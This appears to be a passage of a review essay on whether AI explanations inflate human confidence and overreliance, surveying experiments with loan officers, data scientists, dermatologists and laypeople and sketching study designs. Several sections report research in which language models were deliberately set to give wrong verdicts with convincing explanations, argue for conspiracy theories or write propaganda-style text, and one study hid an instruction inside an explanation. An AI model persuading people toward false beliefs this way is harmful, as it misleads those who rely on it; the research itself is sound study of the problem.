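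Vasconcelos and colleagues make a narrower objection. They accept that people use both kinds of thinking, often together, but deny that overreliance is inevitable. In their view, explanations failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task alone. They would therefore make explanations easier to verify, whereas Buçinca and colleagues want designers to make people engage with the explanations.

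The two accounts overlap more than they first appear to. Buçinca and colleagues also say that people avoid analytic thinking because it takes effort, and that rules of thumb are often useful, even to experts. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the weighing of costs and benefits as subconscious, so a fast, automatic process could do it. Both accounts can explain why a larger bonus reduces overreliance. The money may motivate people to think analytically, as in Buçinca and colleagues' account, or make checking worthwhile, as in Vasconcelos and colleagues' account.

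The two accounts differ more clearly about empty, or "placebic", explanations, which do not make checking easier. Such an explanation should not change reliance if the cost-benefit account is right, but should increase it if the heuristic account is right, because it looks like a reason. Experiments with empty explanations have had mixed results. A decisive experiment would measure how confident people are in wrong outputs.

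### Why a remedy that works does not identify the cause

Cognitive forcing reduces overreliance, but this does not prove that people were not thinking before, because each design that Buçinca and colleagues tested changed more than the amount of thought.

People who had to choose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion could not anchor on it. The researchers mention anchoring as a reason for this design, citing an earlier study in which people decided better if they made their own judgement first. The 30-second delay also gave participants time to form an opinion. With the button, some participants may never have looked at the suggestion, in which case they could not have overrelied on it.

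Vasconcelos and colleagues offer another interpretation, that forcing designs increase the time or effort it takes to rely on the AI. If an officer has to wait 30 seconds for the model's answer, she may as well spend the time reading the file. She would then catch more of the model's errors even if she still ignored the explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues did not record whether participants read the explanations, and no group used a forcing design without an explanation. So their experiment can't show whether forcing made people examine the explanation, examine the meal or simply distrust the AI.

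The bank could separate these possibilities by giving some officers a real reason and others an empty one, and making half of each group commit to an estimate before seeing the output. All the officers would rate, as a percentage, how likely each output was to be right. If forcing an early estimate works by making people examine explanations, it should reduce confidence in wrong outputs more when the reason is real, because an empty reason contains nothing to examine. If it helps equally with both kinds of reason, the officers are probably checking the file instead. If it lowers confidence in right and wrong outputs alike, it has only made them more sceptical.

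## Checking whether experts are affected in the same way

Most participants in the experiments so far were laypeople doing an unfamiliar task with an unfamiliar system. Hospitals and banks give explanations to professionals, who may react differently.

A professional can be an expert in the task or in AI. A loan officer with twenty years' experience may see at once that a refusal makes no sense without knowing what a SHAP value measures, while the data scientist who built the bank's model may understand SHAP values but know very little about borrowers.

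### What the mechanisms predict for experts

Each of the five mechanisms could affect these two kinds of expert differently:

| Mechanism | Expert in the task | Expert in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading | Finds professional terms easy to read | Finds charts of feature importances easy to read |
| Illusion of understanding | May mistake knowing the task for knowing the model | May mistake knowing the tool for knowing this particular model |
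| Confirmation bias | Has firm beliefs that an explanation can seem to support | Has firm beliefs about what a good model looks like |
| Anchoring | Often forms her own opinion quickly, which may weaken the pull of a highlight | Has no obvious protection on an unfamiliar task |
| Rules of thumb | Can check the output cheaply, so has less need of them | Can check the explanation more cheaply, but may trust a tool for its reputation |

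Expertise could reduce overconfidence, because experts can check explanations more easily, or increase it, because experts may have a stronger confirmation bias. If a study finds that experts are misled less often than novices, the first effect may have outweighed the second.

Experts can also be more confident than novices without being more overconfident, because they are right more often. Suppose the bank's explanations change nobody's accuracy. Experienced officers get 88% of files right, and they are 89% sure without an explanation and 93% sure with one. New officers get 70% right, and they are 72% sure without an explanation and 82% sure with one. The experienced officers are surer in both conditions, but the explanation inflates their confidence by only 4 points, compared with 10 for the new officers. The bank can discover this difference only if it tests both groups with and without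 explanations.

### Data scientists and a faulty dataset

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known study of AI experts. Its 11 participants, who worked with machine learning at a large technology company, received a dataset, a trained model and a tool for explaining the model. The model used 1994 census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

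Six participants had a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so people can read the model directly from its charts. The other five had SHAP charts for a model made of many decision trees. Everyone received a printed tutorial.

The researchers had first interviewed six other data scientists about common problems in their work, and then built these problems into the exercise. They counted a problem as spotted if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it, or said that it needed more testing:

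| Problem | Participants who spotted it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| A model trained on data from 1994 may not work today | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| A false age of 38 for 10% of the people with high incomes | 4 |
| Two features with the same information about education | 3 |
| Arbitrary bands for working hours | 3 |
| Three different names for the same kind of government job | 1 |

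Data scientists could spot the first problem without looking at a chart. The last four were faults in the data that the charts could have helped reveal. The 11 participants had 44 chances to spot one of these faults and did so 11 times, even though the scoring was generous.

They were still fairly confident. On a seven-point scale, they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 on average, and that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. These ratings look too high for people who missed so much. But nobody did the exercise without a tool, so the experiment can't show that the charts raised anyone's confidence, or that the participants would have found more faults without them.

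The participants' comments suggest several reasons for their confidence. Some trusted the tools because other people used them. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". This rule of thumb relies on the tool's reputation, so a layperson who had never heard of SHAP could not have used it. Another participant noticed that an age of 38 seemed to raise income more than any other age, had no idea why, and concluded that it "makes sense".

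The participant who trusted SHAP because it was publicly available also checked one result with a separate statistical test. The test's result for age matched SHAP's, and the participant gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the test used the same data, with the same false ages, so the results were bound to match. Experts can check results more easily, but a check that has the same fault it is meant to find only makes them more confident in a mistake.

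Two of the 11, by contrast, largely stopped using the tools. One of them had become sceptical after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its values.

### Scrambled explanations

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the features with the least influence on the prediction appeared to have the most.

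Scrambling the names in the charts tested whether experts examine an explanation or only notice that there is one. People who saw scrambled charts were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable. Scrambling should have made no difference if they had only noticed the charts, so at least some of them had looked at the content.

But scrambling did not significantly change how confident participants were that the explanations were reasonable, or how many voiced suspicions about the tool. Both groups saw the same model, and only the explanations differed. Participants who saw a scrambled chart seem to have believed it and blamed the model. Their doubts about the model were partly justified, because the researchers had trained it on faulty data, but participants who saw the real charts had just as much reason to doubt it.

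Scrambling also did not significantly change how ready participants thought the model was for use. About two thirds of all participants thought it was ready, while 14.2% gave it a neutral rating and 18.3% a low one. Many based this judgment on intuition from earlier projects. Kaur and colleagues suggest that the charts encouraged fast, automatic thinking, but this remains an interpretation because they did not vary how much thought people gave to the charts, for instance with a forcing design.

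The survey also asked participants what the axes of the charts represented. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score in the charts that explained a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half had no correct idea, and many of them thought the score was the model's prediction.

This looks like an illusion of understanding, but the evidence is mixed. Participants who were more confident in their understanding also did better on four multiple-choice questions about the charts, with a correlation of 0.49, so their confidence had some basis. However, those questions tested whether people could read a chart, for example by naming the third most important feature, which someone can do without knowing what the score means. Kaur and colleagues did not test for the illusion directly by asking participants to rate their understanding again after trying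 to describe the axes, as in the standard procedure.

More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable. Experience correlated with these two kinds of confidence at −0.17 and −0.27, so it accounts for about 3% and 7% of the variation. These correlations are weak, although Kaur and colleagues call them strong, and they come from an unplanned analysis. A participant with four years' experience saw no problems in a scrambled explanation, while one with two months' experience worried about the strange jump in income in the late thirties.

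People who audit large language models also use explanations to look for hidden faults. But Kaur and colleagues studied only models that use tabular data. An auditor of a language model works with different tools and has no simple list of features to compare with her expectations.

### Robots that explain themselves in numbers

These two studies can't show how AI experts differ from other people, because everyone in them knew something about machine learning. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 American undergraduates taking a course in AI with 83 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The two groups were similar in age and education.

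Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots performed the same actions, with the same successes and failures, and differed only in how they explained themselves. One gave reasons in ordinary language. Another only announced each action, as in "I will move right". The third displayed the Q-values that its program used to choose actions. Q-values are numbers that estimate how useful each possible action would be, but the researchers did not label them or show which number belonged to which action.

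Participants then ranked the robots, without ties, on five qualities, including intelligence and their own confidence in each robot's ability to do its task. Since the robots behaved identically, people who judged only by behaviour would have ranked them arbitrarily, and their choices would have averaged out. Any consistent tendency to rank one robot's ability higher must therefore have come from its explanations.

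Both the AI students and the people without AI training generally ranked the robot that gave reasons first. People without AI training were significantly more confident in the robot that announced its actions than in the one that displayed numbers. The AI students were about equally confident in those two, and they considered the one with the numbers more intelligent. Across all five qualities, an AI student's odds of ranking the robot that displayed numbers higher were about twice those of someone without AI training.

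The AI students ranked the robot with the numbers below the one that announced its actions for understandability, but above it for intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with the fluency account, in which the students would favour the numbers for being easy to take in, at least for judgements of intelligence.

An earlier description of the study, *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), attributes the results to two rules of thumb. AI students associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking even when they could not fully understand them. Some people without AI training thought that the robot must be intelligent because they could not understand its numbers.

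These reasons come from participants' written comments on their rankings, so they are more informative than a researcher's guess, but the experiment did not test them. The students had recently taken exams on the kind of program that controlled the robots, so some may have guessed that the numbers were Q-values. They could reasonably have inferred from this that the robot was comparing its options, but not that it compared them better than the other robots did. Random numbers would have made a better test, because if AI students had ranked a robot that showed them just as highly, their preference could not have come from information in the numbers.

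Rankings also can't be used to measure overconfidence in the usual sense, because a student may rank a robot first while thinking that all three are unreliable. The participants with AI training were students, and an engineer who has spent years finding errors in such numbers might be less impressed by them.

### Text, bar charts and experience with AI

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, measured whether people accepted wrong outputs, which neither Kaur and colleagues nor Ehsan and colleagues did. Their 283 participants, recruited online, saw data about Portuguese university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI's suggestion, which was right in 11 of 15 cases, and could change their answer.

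Some participants saw no explanation. The others saw feature importances as highlights in the table of data, as a bar chart or as written text. Participants also reported whether they had experience with AI. The table shows how often they switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it:

| Explanation and participants | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no AI experience | 73.3% | 76.7% |
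| Text, AI experience | 36.9% | 51.1% |
| Bar chart, AI experience | 59.0% | 53.0% |

Text most often misled people without AI experience. They followed it almost as often when it supported a wrong suggestion as when it supported a right one. People with AI experience resisted the text better, but bar charts misled them most often. They followed the charts slightly more when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

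Spillner and colleagues did not test the differences in the table for statistical significance. If the differences are real, each group may have trusted the format it was used to, since AI tools often present feature importances as bar charts and everyone is used to reading text. But the researchers did not ask participants which format they found familiar. They did find that AI experience significantly weakened the tendency of text to change people's minds, compared with no explanation. However, they collected the data for text and bar charts in a second round, with a different model from the one used for highlights and for no explanation, so the change of model may have contributed to that result.

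Across all formats, people with AI experience switched to a wrong suggestion 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for people without it. They also switched to a correct one less often (47.1% compared with 51.0%). They may have been a little better at telling good suggestions from bad, or mainly more sceptical of both. They did not spend significantly longer on the explanations, so there is no sign that more careful reading explains why they switched less.

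Many participants hardly read the explanations. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. In that case, the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice. Participants generally took about half as long to make their final decision when the AI agreed with them. This is consistent with people accepting confirmation without examining it, but people who are already satisfied with their answer may see no reason to read on.

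Spillner and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their results concern overreliance. Their participants also reported their own AI experience, and having such experience takes much less expertise than working as a data scientist.

Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, gives a more favourable account of experts. Participants reviewed loan applications with two models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65% accurate. Sunny reports that explanations influenced novices the most, while experts' trust was "calibrated" to both systems. But only 15 people took part, spread over four kinds of explanation and three levels of familiarity with AI, or about one person for each combination. The paper also gives no separate figures for experts and measured trust with a questionnaire, so it is very weak evidence that experts are better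 calibrated.

Familiarity seems to make tools feel easier. In a survey for *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), experienced participants generally found two explanation tools easy to understand, while only one of the less experienced participants did. But only half of the experienced developers thought the tools helped with finding faults, and the other half were neutral. So experts can find an explanation easy without thinking it useful for every purpose.

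### What expertise in the task changes

Two experiments described earlier support different predictions about people who know the task well. Bauer and colleagues' property professionals gave less weight to SHAP values that contradicted their beliefs, and seemed to do so more when they held those beliefs firmly. If experts hold more firm beliefs, confirmation bias could affect them more. But in Nourani and colleagues' study of insect pictures, people with training in entomology lost more trust than others when they saw the system's errors first, presumably because their training helped them recognise the errors.

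Few studies directly compare experts with non-experts. Müller examined whether saliency maps help some people more than others, for instance depending on their expertise, but found only limited evidence on this question.

### Dermatologists who become more confident

Some of the clearest evidence that explanations raise experts' confidence comes from medicine. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. It explains each diagnosis with the features that dermatologists look for and shows where they are in the image. According to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, 116 clinicians took part in the evaluation.

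Dermatologists were significantly more confident in their diagnoses, and trusted the system significantly more, when they had these explanations than when they had a conventional AI system without them. Chanda and colleagues also assessed accuracy, but they do not claim an improvement over conventional AI in their summary of the results. The increase in confidence alone does not show that the dermatologists became overconfident.

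The researchers designed the system partly because they worried about confirmation bias. Suppose a conventional saliency map highlights the lower left of a mole. A dermatologist looks there, finds a feature typical of melanoma and assumes that the AI based its diagnosis on it. But the AI may have responded to something else in that area, such as a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark. An expert may be more likely than a layperson to make this mistake, because a layperson would not recognise the medical feature.

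Naming the feature removes some of this guesswork. But Chanda and colleagues compared their explanations with no explanation, so we can't tell from this comparison whether these explanations reduce confirmation bias more than an ordinary saliency map would.

Their design could even encourage confirmation bias. The researchers trained the system on explanations written by dermatologists, and its explanations closely matched those of dermatologists. Doctors will often find an explanation in their own terms sensible, perhaps even when the diagnosis is wrong. To test this, researchers could ask dermatologists to rate the explanations of right and wrong diagnoses without telling them which were which. If the ratings did not differ but the explanations still made dermatologists more confident, the increase in confidence would be unwarranted.

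Experts may also ignore explanations. Chanda and colleagues mention an earlier large study in which medical professionals examining skin images mostly ignored the explanations. Professionals who can diagnose a mole in seconds may have little need for an explanation, and if they ignore it, only its presence can influence them, not its content.

### Accuracy and eye movements

In a follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then with its explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles identified correctly, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanations (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

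If the explanations caused this gain, a dermatologist would be justified in becoming about 3 points more confident on average. But everyone saw the same images in both phases, with the explanations in the second, so some of the gain may have come from looking at each image again. To rule this out, the researchers could have given half of the dermatologists a second look without explanations.

The earlier increases in confidence and trust were self-reported, and Chanda and colleagues note that such ratings can reflect a wish to meet the researchers' expectations. In the follow-up, they therefore tracked the dermatologists' eye movements, using webcams for most participants and a more precise device for the rest.

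Eye movements can show whether checking an AI's diagnosis really takes experts less effort. Chanda and colleagues describe a study by Dreiseitl and colleagues in which 16 people with different amounts of training, working without AI help, examined 28 images of skin. The experts were faster and more accurate than the others, and their eyes stopped at fewer points. A doctor who needs only a few glances to form her own diagnosis can easily compare it with the AI's.

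In the follow-up, dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the AI or when the mole was complex, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. Spillner and colleagues' online participants also took longer to decide when the AI disagreed with them. Both experts and laypeople may therefore look less carefully when the AI agrees with them, which would make them unlikely to notice when they and the AI are both wrong.

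## Separating the mechanisms in a single study

Dermatologists became more confident when an AI explained its diagnoses in their own terms. Ease of reading, confirmation bias or a rule of thumb could each account for this. A study can distinguish these mechanisms only if they predict different results, so a researcher should decide in advance which result would count against each one.

### A test for each mechanism

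The table gives one test for each mechanism, with the bank's loan officers as participants. In every test, officers judge the same files with the same outputs and state their confidence as a percentage.

| Mechanism | What to vary | What to hold fixed | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading | Clear or faint type | Wording and length | Officers find clear type easier and are more confident, but no more accurate | Officers find clear type easier but are no more confident |
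| Illusion of understanding | Whether officers try to explain the model or a zipper | The explanations they have seen | Explaining the model lowers their confidence in understanding it more than explaining a zipper does | Both tasks lower it equally |
| Confirmation bias | Whether a feature list matches beliefs the officer stated earlier | How often the output is right | A match raises confidence, even after practice has shown that it means nothing | After practice, a match makes no difference |
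| Anchoring | Which part of the file a highlight marks | Size and number of highlights | A highlight on an irrelevant item shifts decisions, and officers miss problems elsewhere without becoming less confident | Only highlights on relevant items change decisions |
| Rules of thumb | No explanation, an empty one or a real one | Length of the empty and real texts | The empty text raises confidence about as much as the real one, whether the output is right or wrong | Only the real text changes confidence |

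Each test works only if the change has the intended effect. Even with two versions of each factor, testing all five mechanisms together would create 32 combinations, so the bank should start with the two or three mechanisms it suspects most.

Each officer should also see only one kind of explanation, because confidence gained from one kind might carry over to the next. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was removed.

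### Dividing up a rise in confidence

Suppose the bank randomly assigns officers to four groups, all of which see the model's output. One group sees nothing else. Another also sees a placebic explanation, and a third sees a real reason of the same length. The last group sees a longer text that restates the same reason. Officers in every group decide correctly on 70% of the files:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Added confidence |
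|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | – |
| Placebic | 70% | 76% | 6 points, from presence |
| Short and real | 70% | 78% | 2 points, from content |
| Longer, same content | 70% | 81% | 3 points, from length |

Officers in the last group are 11 points too confident. The presence of an explanation accounts for 6 of these points, its content for 2 and its length for 3. Shortening the explanations would therefore remove only 3 of the 11 points.

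The effect of length may depend on content. To test this, the bank could add a group of officers who see a long placebic text. If they are 79% confident, length adds 3 points even when the text contains no real reason. If they are 76% confident, length matters only when the text contains one.

The 2 points from content could also hide a benefit. Suppose officers with the short real reason are 80% confident when they are right and about 73% confident when they are wrong. Their average is still 78%, but they have a better idea of which decisions to doubt than officers who are 76% confident in every decision.

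The 6-point rise in confidence from the presence of an explanation could come from officers thoughtlessly applying the rule of thumb "it gives reasons, so it is competent". It could also come from a considered belief, such as that a company that explains its model has probably tested it. To separate these possibilities, the bank could make half the officers in the first two groups write down a decision before they see the output. Suppose these officers are 70% confident without an explanation and 71% confident with the placebic one. The effect of presence has then fallen from 6 points to 1, so thoughtless use of the rule is the more likely cause. If the effect had stayed at 6 points, a considered belief would be more plausible.

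The bank needs to require a first answer from both groups because doing so may also change confidence in other ways, for example by stopping officers from anchoring on the output. If these other effects change confidence equally in both groups, the difference between the groups stays the same.

### A good argument for a wrong answer

Explanations could also inflate confidence without any of the five mechanisms. An officer might read the model's reason carefully, compare it with everything she knows, find it a good argument and become more confident. The output could still be wrong if the argument depends on a false claim she can't check.

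If this kind of persuasion is at work, a good argument should raise confidence more than an empty text of the same length, and requiring people to answer first should not remove the effect. In the bank's example, persuasion could explain the 2 points from the explanation's content but not the 6 from its presence. Persuasion would also need a different remedy. *Show me the evidence* (2026) classes cognitive forcing as a remedy that encourages people to consider the evidence for themselves, which would help this officer only if she had evidence other than the explanation.

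Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* that explanations could mislead people badly. They divided 80 people into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw only the claims, some also saw GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation, and some saw Wikipedia passages instead of GPT-3.5's output. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

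| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Participants' comments suggest that some were persuaded by what they read. They often wrote that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia. When people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (40.7%) was that it contradicted itself, which they could notice only by reading it. But others said they trusted GPT-3.5 because they knew nothing about the topic, which is closer to following a rule of thumb.

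People who saw only the claims had neither the verdict nor the explanation, so the drop from 49% to 35% could have come from the wrong verdict alone. The confidence ratings don't tie overconfidence to explanations in particular either, because people with explanations were fairly confident in their wrong judgements, but less so than people who had read the passages.

The group that saw arguments for and against each claim did much better than the group that saw one explanation when GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong, but worse when it was right. The group that saw both sides was given no separate verdict, which may explain part of both differences. The improvement also doesn't show that persuasion was the cause. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions arguments for alternative solutions as a proposed remedy for confirmation bias, so such arguments might help a reader who had looked only for support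 for her own view as well as one who had been persuaded by a one-sided argument.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared explanations with a bare answer, which Si and colleagues had not done. In the study, 125 high-school graduates judged answers by the language model DeepSeek R1 to science and maths problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering) or a summary of it. Others saw arguments that another model had written afterwards.

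| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people with traces distinguished right from wrong about as well as people with two-sided arguments. With 25 people per group, several of these differences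 could be due to chance.

Stronger evidence that language models can argue people into false beliefs comes from conversations rather than from explanations of a model's output. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers had instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. It could substantially change average belief in either direction, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth.

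### Does a more persuasive style persuade people more?

Marusich and colleagues tried to vary persuasiveness directly by using neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations. They told GPT-4o to write the extremely persuasive ones in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The three kinds had similar average lengths and reading levels, so length and reading level probably don't explain any differences in their effects. Each combination of task and condition had 40 participants, who each made 20 test decisions and learned after every one whether it was right.

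The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance, reduce accuracy and weaken the relationship between confidence and accuracy. But reliance rose most with neutral reasons, and they detected no change in accuracy or in that relationship. These results count against the idea that forceful wording persuades people more. They don't rule out that an explanation's content persuades people, because the extreme style changed the quality of the argument as well as its tone. For example, one extreme explanation dismissed any doubt about a student's prospects as "a baseless attack". People also took much longer to decide after reading the extreme explanations, perhaps because they were trying to understand them.

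### Several mechanisms in one experiment

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on several mechanisms at once. The researchers asked 1,192 people to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an older language model. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

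A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. For trivia statements, adding an explanation to the verdict made no significant difference.

The results bear on the mechanisms in different ways:

- **Inattention.** Everyone rated each headline before seeing the verdict, so a forced first answer did not eliminate the effect. But nobody skipped this step, so we can't tell whether it made the effect smaller.
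- **Rules of thumb.** Participants also took a test of how well they resist tempting wrong answers. If snap judgements caused the effect, high scorers should have been better protected, but the researchers found no significant sign of this.
- **Persuasion by content.** Some wrong explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if the explanation were true. These raised belief in false headlines less than valid ones did (p = 0.02), but validity made no significant difference for true headlines.
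- **Ease of reading.** A readability formula did not predict how much wrong explanations raised belief in false headlines. For true headlines, easier explanations were slightly more persuasive (p = 0.05).

The experiment randomly assigned whether people saw explanations, but not how valid or readable those explanations were for a given headline. A far-fetched headline may be both hard to believe and hard to defend with a valid argument, so the headline could have caused the difference in effect between valid and invalid explanations. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare a valid and an invalid explanation for the same wrong verdict. The readability formula also doesn't measure how easy people found the explanations to read.

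In a further analysis, false headlines seemed more believable when the explanations appeared to support the verdict. But GPT-4, another language model, rated how well the public would think the explanations supported it, so this is weaker evidence about what human readers thought.

### Inferring a mechanism from overreliance

Any of the five mechanisms could produce overreliance, as could persuasion or a lack of time, so observing overreliance doesn't show which one caused it. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, a tendency to follow automated advice uncritically, and four that did not. Five of the nine used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who had no stake in the task. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The survey suggests that many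 participants had no incentive to check the AI. But the experts also knew more about their tasks, so incentives may not fully explain the difference.

Researchers can also read a mechanism into someone else's results. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer answers raised confidence. Koch attributes this to a rule of thumb that fluent, lengthy explanations come from an authority, but the original experiment did not test whether people used that rule.

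### What a mediation analysis can establish

Suppose the bank uses a mediation analysis to test whether explanations raise confidence through a feeling of understanding. Its officers make their decisions, state their confidence and then rate their understanding from 1 to 7. Explanations raise confidence by 6 percentage points and the understanding rating by 1 point. Among officers who saw the same kind of explanation, each extra point of understanding goes with 4 more percentage points of confidence. The bank multiplies 1 by 4 and attributes 4 of the 6 percentage points to the feeling of understanding.

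Because the bank assigned explanations at random, it can conclude that the explanations raised the understanding rating. But it did not randomly assign how well officers felt they understood, so it can't conclude that this feeling raised their confidence. Confidence may instead have led officers to rate their understanding higher, or some officers may give high ratings to everything. The analysis could produce the same 4 points even if the feeling of understanding had no effect on confidence.

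A comparison by Palod and colleagues has the same problem. Participants judged each answer and then rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they rated the reasoning trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. Finding a trace helpful may have led them to accept the answer, but having accepted an answer also gave them a reason to rate its trace helpful.

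Asking for the ratings before the decision would prevent the decision from influencing them, but some people would still rate everything highly. A better test would change people's feeling of understanding directly, as the zipper comparison does, and measure whether their confidence in their decisions also changes.

### Keeping length and content apart

If a longer explanation also gives an extra reason, a researcher can't tell whether the reason or the length raised confidence. Length and content are hard to separate when a language model writes the explanations. Marusich and colleagues cite research in which prompts for different persuasive styles produced texts of very different lengths, and limiting the length could make them less persuasive. The bank could ask people outside the study to list the claims in each version, and discard any pair of explanations whose lists differ.

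### How many participants the study needs

A study can use the right groups and still be too small to distinguish the mechanisms. Suppose officers' average confidence has a standard deviation of 12 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting each effect in the bank's example at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need roughly these numbers:

| Effect | Officers per group | Groups compared |
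|---|---|---|
| Presence, 6 points | 63 | 2 |
| Length, 3 points | 250 | 2 |
| Content, 2 points | 565 | 2 |
| Forced first answer cuts the presence effect from 6 points to 1 | 180 | 4 |

The last row is an interaction, where the size of one effect depends on another factor. Detecting it requires more people than detecting the presence effect because the estimate combines the errors in four averages instead of two. With groups of 16, as in Si and colleagues' study, the bank could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. A study that small could easily miss every effect in the table, so a non-significant result would not be good evidence against any of the mechanisms.

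The bank could use fewer officers if it asked each one to rate her confidence before and after the explanation, because differences between officers would then matter less. But if she has to decide before the first rating, that forced first answer may reduce the effect the bank wants to measure.
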